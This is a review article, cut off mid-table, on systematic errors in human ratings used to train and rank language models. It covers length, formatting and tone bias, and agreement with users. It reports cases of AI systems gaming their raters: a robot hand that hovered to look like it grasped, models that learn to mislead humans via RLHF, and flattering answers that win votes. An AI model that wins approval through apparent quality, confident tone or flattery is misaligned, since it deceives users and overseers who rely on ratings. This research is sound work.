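# Systematic errors in human ratings of language model answers: the evidence

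## How human ratings become a training signal, and what counts as a systematic error

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human preferences. People read a model's answers and indicate which they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to write answers of that kind. Public leaderboards also use such preferences to rank finished models. Both practices rely on the assumption that people tend to prefer the better answer. This is roughly right, but some of people's errors lean in a predictable direction.

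In an early example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using human choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand instead learned to hover in front of the object, where it seemed from the camera's angle to have taken hold. Raters could not tell this from a real grasp on their screens, so both could earn approval. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It is much less obvious what would give raters similar help with a legal memo or a page of medical advice.

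### From a choice to a score

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The second paper is a convenient guide to the steps.

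Ouyang and colleagues began with a model that had learned to continue internet text, and trained it first on sample answers written by people. They then collected several of the model's answers to each prompt and asked a paid contractor to rank them. In the simplest case the contractor picks the better of two answers, which is called a preference comparison. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers and split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 comparisons. They used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how well people would like the answer. In the last step the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them without any person reading them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language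 model from moving too far from its starting point, because it could otherwise produce answers whose scores no longer reliably predicted what people would like.

The reward model saves money. Christiano and colleagues point out that when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, a person cannot judge all of it. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, also finds that rankings are easier to collect than numerical scores but less detailed, since a ranking does not record what was wrong with the losing answer.

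Turning choices into scores takes one formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function, σ, converts any difference in scores into a probability. If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 73% that people will choose A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

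Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and 60 out of 100 raters pick the longer one. The scores that best fit those votes put the longer answer ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The same votes would produce the same gap if the longer answer really were better. If raters show this preference across many prompts, the reward model will learn to score longer answers slightly higher, and the training that follows can repeatedly reward the language model for length.

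The procedure is still in use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, describes the same formula as the common way to model preferences. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) name preferences as one of two dominant training signals for tasks where no program can check the answer. The other is the rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to mark each answer.

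### True quality, the rating and the imitation of the rating

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities in RLHF. True quality is what the developers want, for example that a program works. The human rating is one person's judgment, made in limited time. The reward model's score is an automatic imitation of that judgment. Each is easier to obtain than the one before, but the reward model's score inherits the errors in the human ratings it imitates.

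Errors can therefore enter in two places. The reward model may predict human ratings badly and give a high score to text that any reader would reject, but a developer who looks at a few samples will probably notice. The ratings themselves may also differ from the true quality of the answers. This is harder to notice, because the developer is likely to share the weakness that misled the raters.

Results from Wen and colleagues illustrate the second gap. The researchers asked computer science and engineering students to decide within ten minutes whether a program was correct. The students mostly wrote a few simple test cases, so the researchers imitated them with a crude rule that accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests in a much larger set. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one student and another. Actual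 correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the students' verdicts, so it predicted them less well than the rule did.

### Noise, taste and systematic error

Much of the gap between human ratings and true quality is random noise rather than systematic error. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favored the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so more often when their preference was strong (74%) than when it was slight (59%). Ten people is a very small sample, but a larger group is unlikely to be perfectly consistent. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such noise in their reward model by assuming that one response in ten was random. Noise at that rate pulls preferences towards an even split without reversing them, so a true preference of 73% is measured as about 71%. Using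 more raters also helps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority of three labelers instead of a single one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

A second source of disagreement is legitimate differences in taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers, and found real disagreement over which was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples of these disputes that they read, the desired amount of detail played a part in about four out of ten, whereas factual errors and similar defects played a part in 14% of one sample and 24% of the other. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. A reader who wants a checklist and a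 reader who wants a quick reply will choose differently, and neither has made a mistake. Reward models tend to score one answer above the other by almost as much when people are split as when they agree, but that is a failure to represent varied preferences and not an error by the raters.

Ratings contain systematic error when they depart from quality in a predictable direction. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, shows how this differs from differences in taste. Expert judges disagreed with each other in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, mostly because the prompt had no single right answer. Visitors agreed with the experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed among themselves, and the paper attributes most of this extra gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Overlooking an error can only make an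 answer look better than it is, so the effect does not average out. If every rater skips the same check, adding more raters will not correct the result, even though they will agree closely with each other. Yang and colleagues argue that high agreement in human evaluation may only mean that raters have converged on the same surface cues.

The line between taste, good judgment and error can be very hard to draw, and length is the standard example. A length bias is a preference for the longer answer beyond what its extra content is worth, but that worth is hard to judge. Yang and colleagues had a model write legal work at three levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to assess it. In 99.3% of comparisons, the longer answer was also the better one. The researchers then rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the stronger one and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 such pairs. These lawyers had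 preferred the better answer 70.3% of the time before the change, and preferred it 43.7% of the time afterwards.

How much of the original preference was due to length? Yang and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Let L be the contribution of length, in percentage points, and Q the contribution of everything else. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 before the change, and
50 + Q − L = 43.7 after it,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the better answer's advantage over a coin toss went with its length. It is tempting to call this a length bias of 13 points, but Yang and colleagues decline to do so, and they seem right to. The calculation assumes that the rewriting changed nothing except length. A model that has to fill more pages may also cover more issues, and a lawyer has good reason to value coverage.

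Other researchers have had the same problem. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), which mainly concerns AI systems acting as judges, divides the appeal of an answer into the amount of information it contains and a "desirability" that does not depend on length. On this view, some of the preference for longer answers is a preference for more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the influence of length from reward scores, but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since users sometimes ask for more detail. To show that raters are mistaken, a study needs a standard of quality other than their ratings.

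### Gold labels and the false positive rate

Such a standard is called a gold label, which is the best available record of whether an answer is correct, obtained independently of the ratings under test. Wen and colleagues used two kinds. For questions about long passages, three to five people had determined the right answer without a time limit, while the raters in the experiment had three minutes. For programs, the standard was a set of about 34 tests per problem. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used a weaker standard in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and described the result as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true error rates. In some fields, even a standard like this is hard to get. Yang and colleagues note that the outcome of a court case is a poor label for the quality of a brief, since a strong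 brief can lose when the facts are unfavorable.

With gold labels in hand, a researcher can separate approval, meaning how often raters accept an answer, from the false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that they accept. The following figures are invented. Three models each answer 100 questions:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 | 60 |
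| Correct answers that raters accept | 54 | 72 | 54 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 16 | 8 | 26 |
| Approval | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 65% |

Models 2 and 3 are equally large improvements on Model 1 if approval is the only measure. Model 2's approval is ten points higher because it is right more often. Model 3 is right exactly as often as Model 1, but more raters approve of its wrong answers.

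A model's false positive rate can rise even if the model hasn't become better at misleading raters. If it stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining mistakes will be subtle, and raters will miss a larger share of them. Wen and colleagues guard against this by comparing two versions of a model only on questions that both got wrong.

### Who does the rating, and what each kind of study can establish

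Raters come in two main groups, and findings about one may not apply to the other. Paid annotators follow instructions to judge answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors through a screening test, trained them and answered their queries in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that the contractors had not written most of the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. The instructions also shape what a rating measures. The team prioritized helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but told the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

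Ordinary users judge answers to their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names. Visitors have the advantage of knowing what they meant, but they have often asked because they did not know the answer. Nobody trains them or pays them to be accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their question-answering raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Developers train on users' votes as well as on annotators' judgments, so the weaknesses of both groups matter. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose judgments trained it, because the evaluation will reward the model for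 matching any quirk they share.

A study's design limits its conclusions as much as its choice of raters does. Recorded votes cover real use on a large scale, but a feature that raters favor may only be correlated with quality. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its overall rating, but could not tell which influenced the other. An experiment that changes only the wording of an answer can show that wording affects ratings, provided the content has stayed the same. Comparing ratings with gold labels shows how often raters are wrong, but only on questions with a settled answer, and it may not show why. Testing whether training exploits a weakness in the raters requires training a model on their judgments and checking the results, and the finding applies most directly to the model, reward and raters studied.

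## What large collections of recorded votes show

Several large collections of human choices between model answers are public. Each entry contains a prompt, the competing answers and which one a person preferred, but seldom the reason. To find out what the preferred answers have in common, researchers record features of each answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. They then fit a regression that predicts people's choices from the differences in these features.

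The regression uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but builds the difference in scores out of separate parts:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here d₁ is the difference between A and B on the first feature, w₁ is the weight of that feature, and so on. Fitting the model finds the weights that best match the recorded choices. If A leads B by 1 on a single feature with a weight of 0.24, A has a 56% chance of winning. The same lead on three such features raises that chance to 67%, so small weights can add up.

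A weight shows the effect of a feature when only the other features on the list are held equal, though researchers usually describe this as "all else equal". The weight on length can therefore still include a reward for content that nobody measured. This problem, called confounding, affects all of the analyses in this section to some degree.

### Length, formatting and tone in Chatbot Arena

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing answers in 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, without using regression. Winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. Links were about equally rare in both, and emojis were more common in losers, so these votes do not support the abstract's claim that human evaluators, among other judges, have a strong bias towards links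 and emojis. GPT-4 did favor both when it judged a different set of answers.

These counts mix the effects of length, formatting and model strength. A long answer has more room for a list, and a strong model may both give better-informed answers and use more formatting. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, used a regression to try to separate these effects. The regression gave each model a weight representing its overall strength and included four style features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

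The raw difference in length would have been a poor measure, because 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. LMSYS therefore used the ratio

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

This ratio is 0.33 when A is twice as long as B, and 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens. The group then normalized the ratio. The post does not describe the method, but the conventional one is to divide by the standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical gap between two answers.

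In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tones into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The weights on length and formatting were as follows:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (2024) | 0.267 | – | – | – |
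| Formatting only (2024) | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting (2024) | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emojis and tone (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

A weight of 0.238 gives an answer that is one unit longer a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model with the same formatting and tone. A lead of two units raises this to 62%. Converting units into words requires knowing how much answers on the site vary in length. If the standard deviation of the ratio were one-third, an answer one unit longer than its rival would be twice as long. The formatting weights are much smaller. The largest in 2025, 0.029 for headers, raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.7%.

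Small weights on length and formatting can still move a model many places on a leaderboard, because many models have similar scores and each has a consistent style. After LMSYS controlled for both, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT stayed first. On difficult prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place. Length explained most of Grok-2-mini's fall, since controlling for length alone put it 15th. Formatting mattered more for GPT-4o-mini, which fell to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for length and to 11th when it controlled only for formatting.

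When Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to their regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones in 64% of direct comparisons, but the regression weights were only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. The weights were larger, at 0.042 and −0.046, when the regression left out length and formatting, so cheerful answers probably won partly because they were also longer or more heavily formatted. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of cases. The researchers suspect that some users wanted rude answers because they had asked the model to insult them for fun.

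### How much of the reward for length is a reward for content?

Longer answers clearly win more often in these votes but, as with the lawyers' preferences, some of that advantage may come from their content. Content could even account for all of it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose raters ignore length and choose the more complete of two answers 80% of the time. In 100 pairs, the longer answer is the more complete one in 60 and the less complete one in 40. It wins 48 of the first group and 8 of the second, or 56 in all. A regression that included length but not completeness would give length a weight of about 0.24, almost exactly the figure from Chatbot Arena, even though these raters ignore length.

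LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Giving each model its own weight solves only part of the problem, because it accounts for differences in average quality between models but not for a model answering some prompts more thoroughly than others.

The table above shows how large such an effect can be. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when the regression left out length and 0.031 when it included length, so nearly three-quarters of their apparent appeal reflected length or something correlated with it. Adding a good measure of completeness might similarly reduce the weight on length or barely change it, and the votes alone are not enough to determine which.

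The same uncertainty applies to leaderboards that correct for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a second such leaderboard, which corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. A correction for length takes the average reward for length away from every model, even one whose extra length is useful. The uncorrected ranking in effect counts all of the advantage of longer answers as deserved and the corrected one counts none of it, but the truth is probably somewhere in between.

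Not every collection shows a preference for length. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the answers their annotators preferred and the ones they rejected. All the answers came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, with a maximum length of 128 tokens, so their lengths probably varied little. The annotators also had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena get no such instructions. Either difference could explain the result, so it does not refute the Arena finding.

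### What people said they wanted and what they rewarded

Comparing the same person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt can reduce confounding. The public dataset PRISM, collected in late 2023, allows this. Its participants first rated how much qualities of an AI's answers, such as being factual, helpful or safe, mattered to them. They then held several conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

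Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed 29,347 of these answers, which came from 21 models and 1,396 participants. Their regression compares answers only within a conversation and controls for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen. They computed 12 features from the text. Seven stood in for qualities in the survey. For example, the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words stood in for factuality. The survey had not asked about the other five: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or validation, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI.

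Length had the strongest association with the scores of all 12 features. An increase of one standard deviation went with 5.6 more points. The strongest of the stand-ins, relevance to the prompt, was worth 3.7 points. Lists and headings added 1.9, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted 2.1. Words of caution, the stand-in for safety, made almost no difference. As a group, the features that nobody had asked about predicted the scores at least as well as the stand-ins did:

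| Features in the regression | Variation in scores explained, within a conversation |
|---|---|
| Model and position only | 19.5% |
| With the seven stand-ins | 22.6% |
| With the five features not in the survey | 23.1% |
| With all twelve | 25.6% |

The comparison between length and factuality is uneven because a computer can count words exactly but can only guess at factuality from the density of names and numbers. That density had almost no relation to how factual and informative participants found an answer, whereas length had a clear one. When two features overlap, a regression tends to attribute their effect to the one that the researcher measured more accurately, so the comparison does not establish that people ask for facts and then reward length. It is also unclear why participants found longer answers more factual. They may have mistaken length for substance, or the longer answers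 may have contained more information.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested whether people reward the qualities they say they value. Using the stand-ins for those qualities, they found no reliable link on average. When they instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or helpful each model was, people who cared more about a quality did give higher scores to the models that others had found strong on it. The apparent gap between what people say and what they reward therefore came at least partly from how the researchers measured the qualities.

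Some participants also seem to have sincerely wanted longer answers. In their written comments, at least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. These figures are rough because they come from an automatic search that missed most requests and wrongly flagged some comments. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later rewarded length less. Participants rewarded length more when the prompt was longer, and also when the topic was controversial, where a short answer is more likely to leave something out. The median answer had only 57 words, so people unsurprisingly wanted more, and the result may not carry over to models that write several pages by default.

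Later in the conversations, participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still earned higher scores, but the difference was 1.8 points per standard deviation, down from 5.6 in the first turn. Two answers from one model probably differ less in quality than answers from different models, so the drop suggests that the first figure partly reflected content and overstates the effect of length itself. The later turns also differ from the first in other ways, so the size of the drop does not measure how much of the first figure was due to content.

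### Agreement with the user

Judging whether an answer agrees with the user is harder than counting its words. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to make such judgments on 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and could also rate them equal.

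The resulting regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs set aside for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. A short list of readable labels therefore predicted these choices almost as well as a large model that could use the full text.

No single feature had a large effect. The strongest ones raised the chance that raters preferred an answer from 50% to about 56%, and matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among them. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues checked the result by leaving out a sixth of the data at a time, and then by removing individual features. Agreement with the user remained one of the best predictors throughout, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one.

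There are reasons not to read too much into agreement's exact rank. Its figure combines two features, one for views the user had stated and one for views the user had implied, because the separate estimates were unreliable. Most of the other qualities had only one feature each. The list included conciseness but not length, so some of the preference for longer answers may have been attributed to features that need space, such as being rigorous or informative. GPT-4 also judged truthfulness without looking anything up, so an answer that repeated a popular misconception would have counted as truthful if GPT-4 made the same mistake.

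*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to votes from Chatbot Arena, with 29 properties and GPT-4-Turbo as the grader. When users had expressed an opinion, they rewarded support for it more than any other property, though this result rests on only 388 pairs. All else equal, voters preferred the answer with fewer severe errors 62.9% of the time. This fell to 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor errors, the latter no better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo, when choosing between answers itself, preferred the one with fewer severe errors 76.2% of the time.

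It is unclear from the votes whether people missed the minor errors or saw them and did not care. It is also unclear why voters in the study clearly disliked answers that admitted the model's limits. They may have been biased against honesty, or they may have had good reason to prefer other answers, because an answer that admits its limits often leaves the question unanswered.

### When the user is right

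Agreeing with the user is a fault only if the user is wrong, or at least not clearly right. The regression on HH-RLHF did not make this distinction, although Sharma and colleagues did in a separate experiment on misconceptions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, applied this distinction to recorded preferences.

The researchers used three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the claims in each prompt into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which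 it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
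| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 56% maximum for any single feature in the earlier regression, although that regression controlled for other features and this analysis did not.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. In all three datasets, the gap in favour of preferred answers was well above average when the user made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if it accepts a claim that called for correction. On this measure the gap shrinks to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the opposite fault, pushing back against a user who was right, had a somewhat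 larger effect. Only the rejected answer had this fault in 6.3% of pairs, and only the preferred answer in 2.2%. Part of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of being corrected without cause.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story in which models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. This seems right for the overall figures. But if most users in the dataset are right, they have good reason to vote for answers that agree with them, and a reward model trained on their votes might then also favor answers that agree with users who are wrong. The researchers raise this possibility but did not train a model on the votes to test it.

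The large exception is the 23.4-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, a category that covers claims about right and wrong and about other people. Here users clearly tended to prefer the answer that took their side, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers reported only categories with more than 100 comparisons, and even with 100 the margin of error would be roughly 13 or 14 points. The true size of the gap is still very uncertain with a margin that wide, especially as this is the largest figure among many. The 2.3-point gap in the other direction in Community Alignment could easily be due to chance.

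### The graders and the instructions

Categories such as "invalid moral claim" depend entirely on how an AI system classified the claims. On 299 test answers, Meta's grader matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that the majority did not.

AI graders agreed with each other much less on the votes themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Any two of the three graders, including the default one, gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable in 54% to 61% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41. The default grader found inappropriate agreement in 42% of answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found it in 31%.

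The overall gaps still appeared when the grader was changed. They ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. Random mistakes by a grader, like random choices by raters, mostly shrink a real difference, so a gap that appears despite them is likely to be real. However, the published comparison of graders covers only these overall gaps, and the figure for invalid moral claims depends much more on individual judgments of validity.

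Systematic grading errors are a more serious concern. If a grader tends to mistake good writing for truthfulness, the weight on truthfulness will include some of the reward for good writing, and raters will appear to care more about truth than they do. There is some reason to worry about this, because versions of GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for both regressions on agreement, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally had a stronger preference for length, lists and bold text than people did. Sharma and colleagues inspected labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, and four researchers on the Arena study by Li and colleagues agreed with 85% of the errors that GPT-4-Turbo had detected. But these checks would not catch a mistake that the AI graders and human readers all make.

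The instructions to raters also differ between datasets. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena rated answers to their own requests. Community Alignment was designed to record a diversity of values, so its annotators may have taken more care over moral questions. The difference of almost 26 points between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment on invalid moral claims could therefore come from the people, the task, the prompts or the answers on offer. Language is probably not the main reason for the smaller overall gap in favour of agreeable answers in Community Alignment, since the gap was only 0.7 points among English-language examples. The effect of high stakes was also inconsistent, as the gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena but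 fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

People can judge the same answers differently depending on how they are asked. Bansal and colleagues had people score answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between the same answers in pairs. The two methods disagreed in 58% of comparisons, including cases where only one of them produced a tie. Many of these pairs were close in quality, so some of the disagreement was surely noise. But in some cases, annotators gave the denser answer a higher score, then chose the more accurate one when they saw both answers together.

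## Experiments that change the wording of an answer: length, confidence and apparent authority

Experiments can separate the appeal of an answer's presentation from the appeal of its content, which recorded votes cannot do. Researchers change the presentation and check accuracy separately. In most of these experiments, people judge how likely an answer is to be correct or whether they would rely on it. These judgments are close to approval but differ from the preference comparisons that companies use to train models.

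### Assertive and cautious answers

Hosking and colleagues asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added instructions to some prompts to change the tone. They told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well, or to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Other instructions were to use simple language or complex language. Raters saw the prompts and answers but not the added instructions.

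Separate groups of paid annotators scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. This separation was sensible because, in an earlier part of the study, people who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. The annotators who marked errors were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Answers written to sound confident might also contain more mistakes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They counted both factual errors and inconsistencies, which are statements that misrepresent the prompt, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article.

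| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, annotators | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, annotators | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The annotators reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They marked factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Lack of subject knowledge cannot fully explain this, because the same thing happened with inconsistencies, which anyone can find by comparing the answer with the prompt. Complex language had much less effect on the annotators, who reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

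These figures are less precise than they look. The 300 examples were split across five versions, about 60 each, so the 24.6% represents only about 15 answers. The annotators' figures are also based on the most common of several verdicts, so an error that only one person noticed usually isn't counted. This exaggerates how much a single annotator misses, though it applies to every version.

The instructions also changed more than the wording. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, but the remaining errors in cautious answers may have been easier to spot. A cleaner experiment would keep the claims the same and change only the tone.

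Answers written under the assertive instruction had slightly higher overall scores than the baseline, and cautious ones had the lowest. This suggests that tone explains some of the 0.68 correlation between assertiveness and quality, but the cautious answers were also less informative, so the direction of influence remains uncertain. Complexity correlated less strongly with quality, at 0.53.

Factual errors had little influence on the overall scores in the earlier part of the study. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to predict the scores of 900 answers from ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller weights. One group marked the errors and another gave the scores, so the scorers may have missed the errors rather than noticed and forgiven them.

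Annotators' general impressions of an answer also affected how many errors they marked. As an attention check, some annotators saw an answer that belonged to a different prompt. They marked more factual errors in these answers, although being irrelevant does not make an answer less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer and let it influence how they judge the details. If so, a confident tone could make a good first impression and lead annotators to miss errors.

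### Length against accuracy

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, separated length from accuracy by fixing the answer first. A model chose an answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, then wrote explanations for it at three lengths and three levels of confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words and contained only a statement of confidence in the answer. Each of 179 participants read explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was right.

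People gave higher probabilities after long explanations than after short ones, and higher probabilities after short ones than after the bare statement. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the extra words also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data moderately favored no real difference. The longer explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong answers.

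A longer explanation should help someone who can check it, but most of these participants could not. On the questions GPT-3.5 had answered, they chose the correct option 51% of the time with the model's help, and the model was right 52% of the time. The result therefore applies most directly to people judging subjects they do not know, as users and paid annotators often do.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested length against factual accuracy. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length and the errors, and then corrected the results by hand. The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts", Wu and Aji's term for people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

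The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of d points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half.

| Version | Length | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
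| Several major factual errors | 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar | 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct | 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

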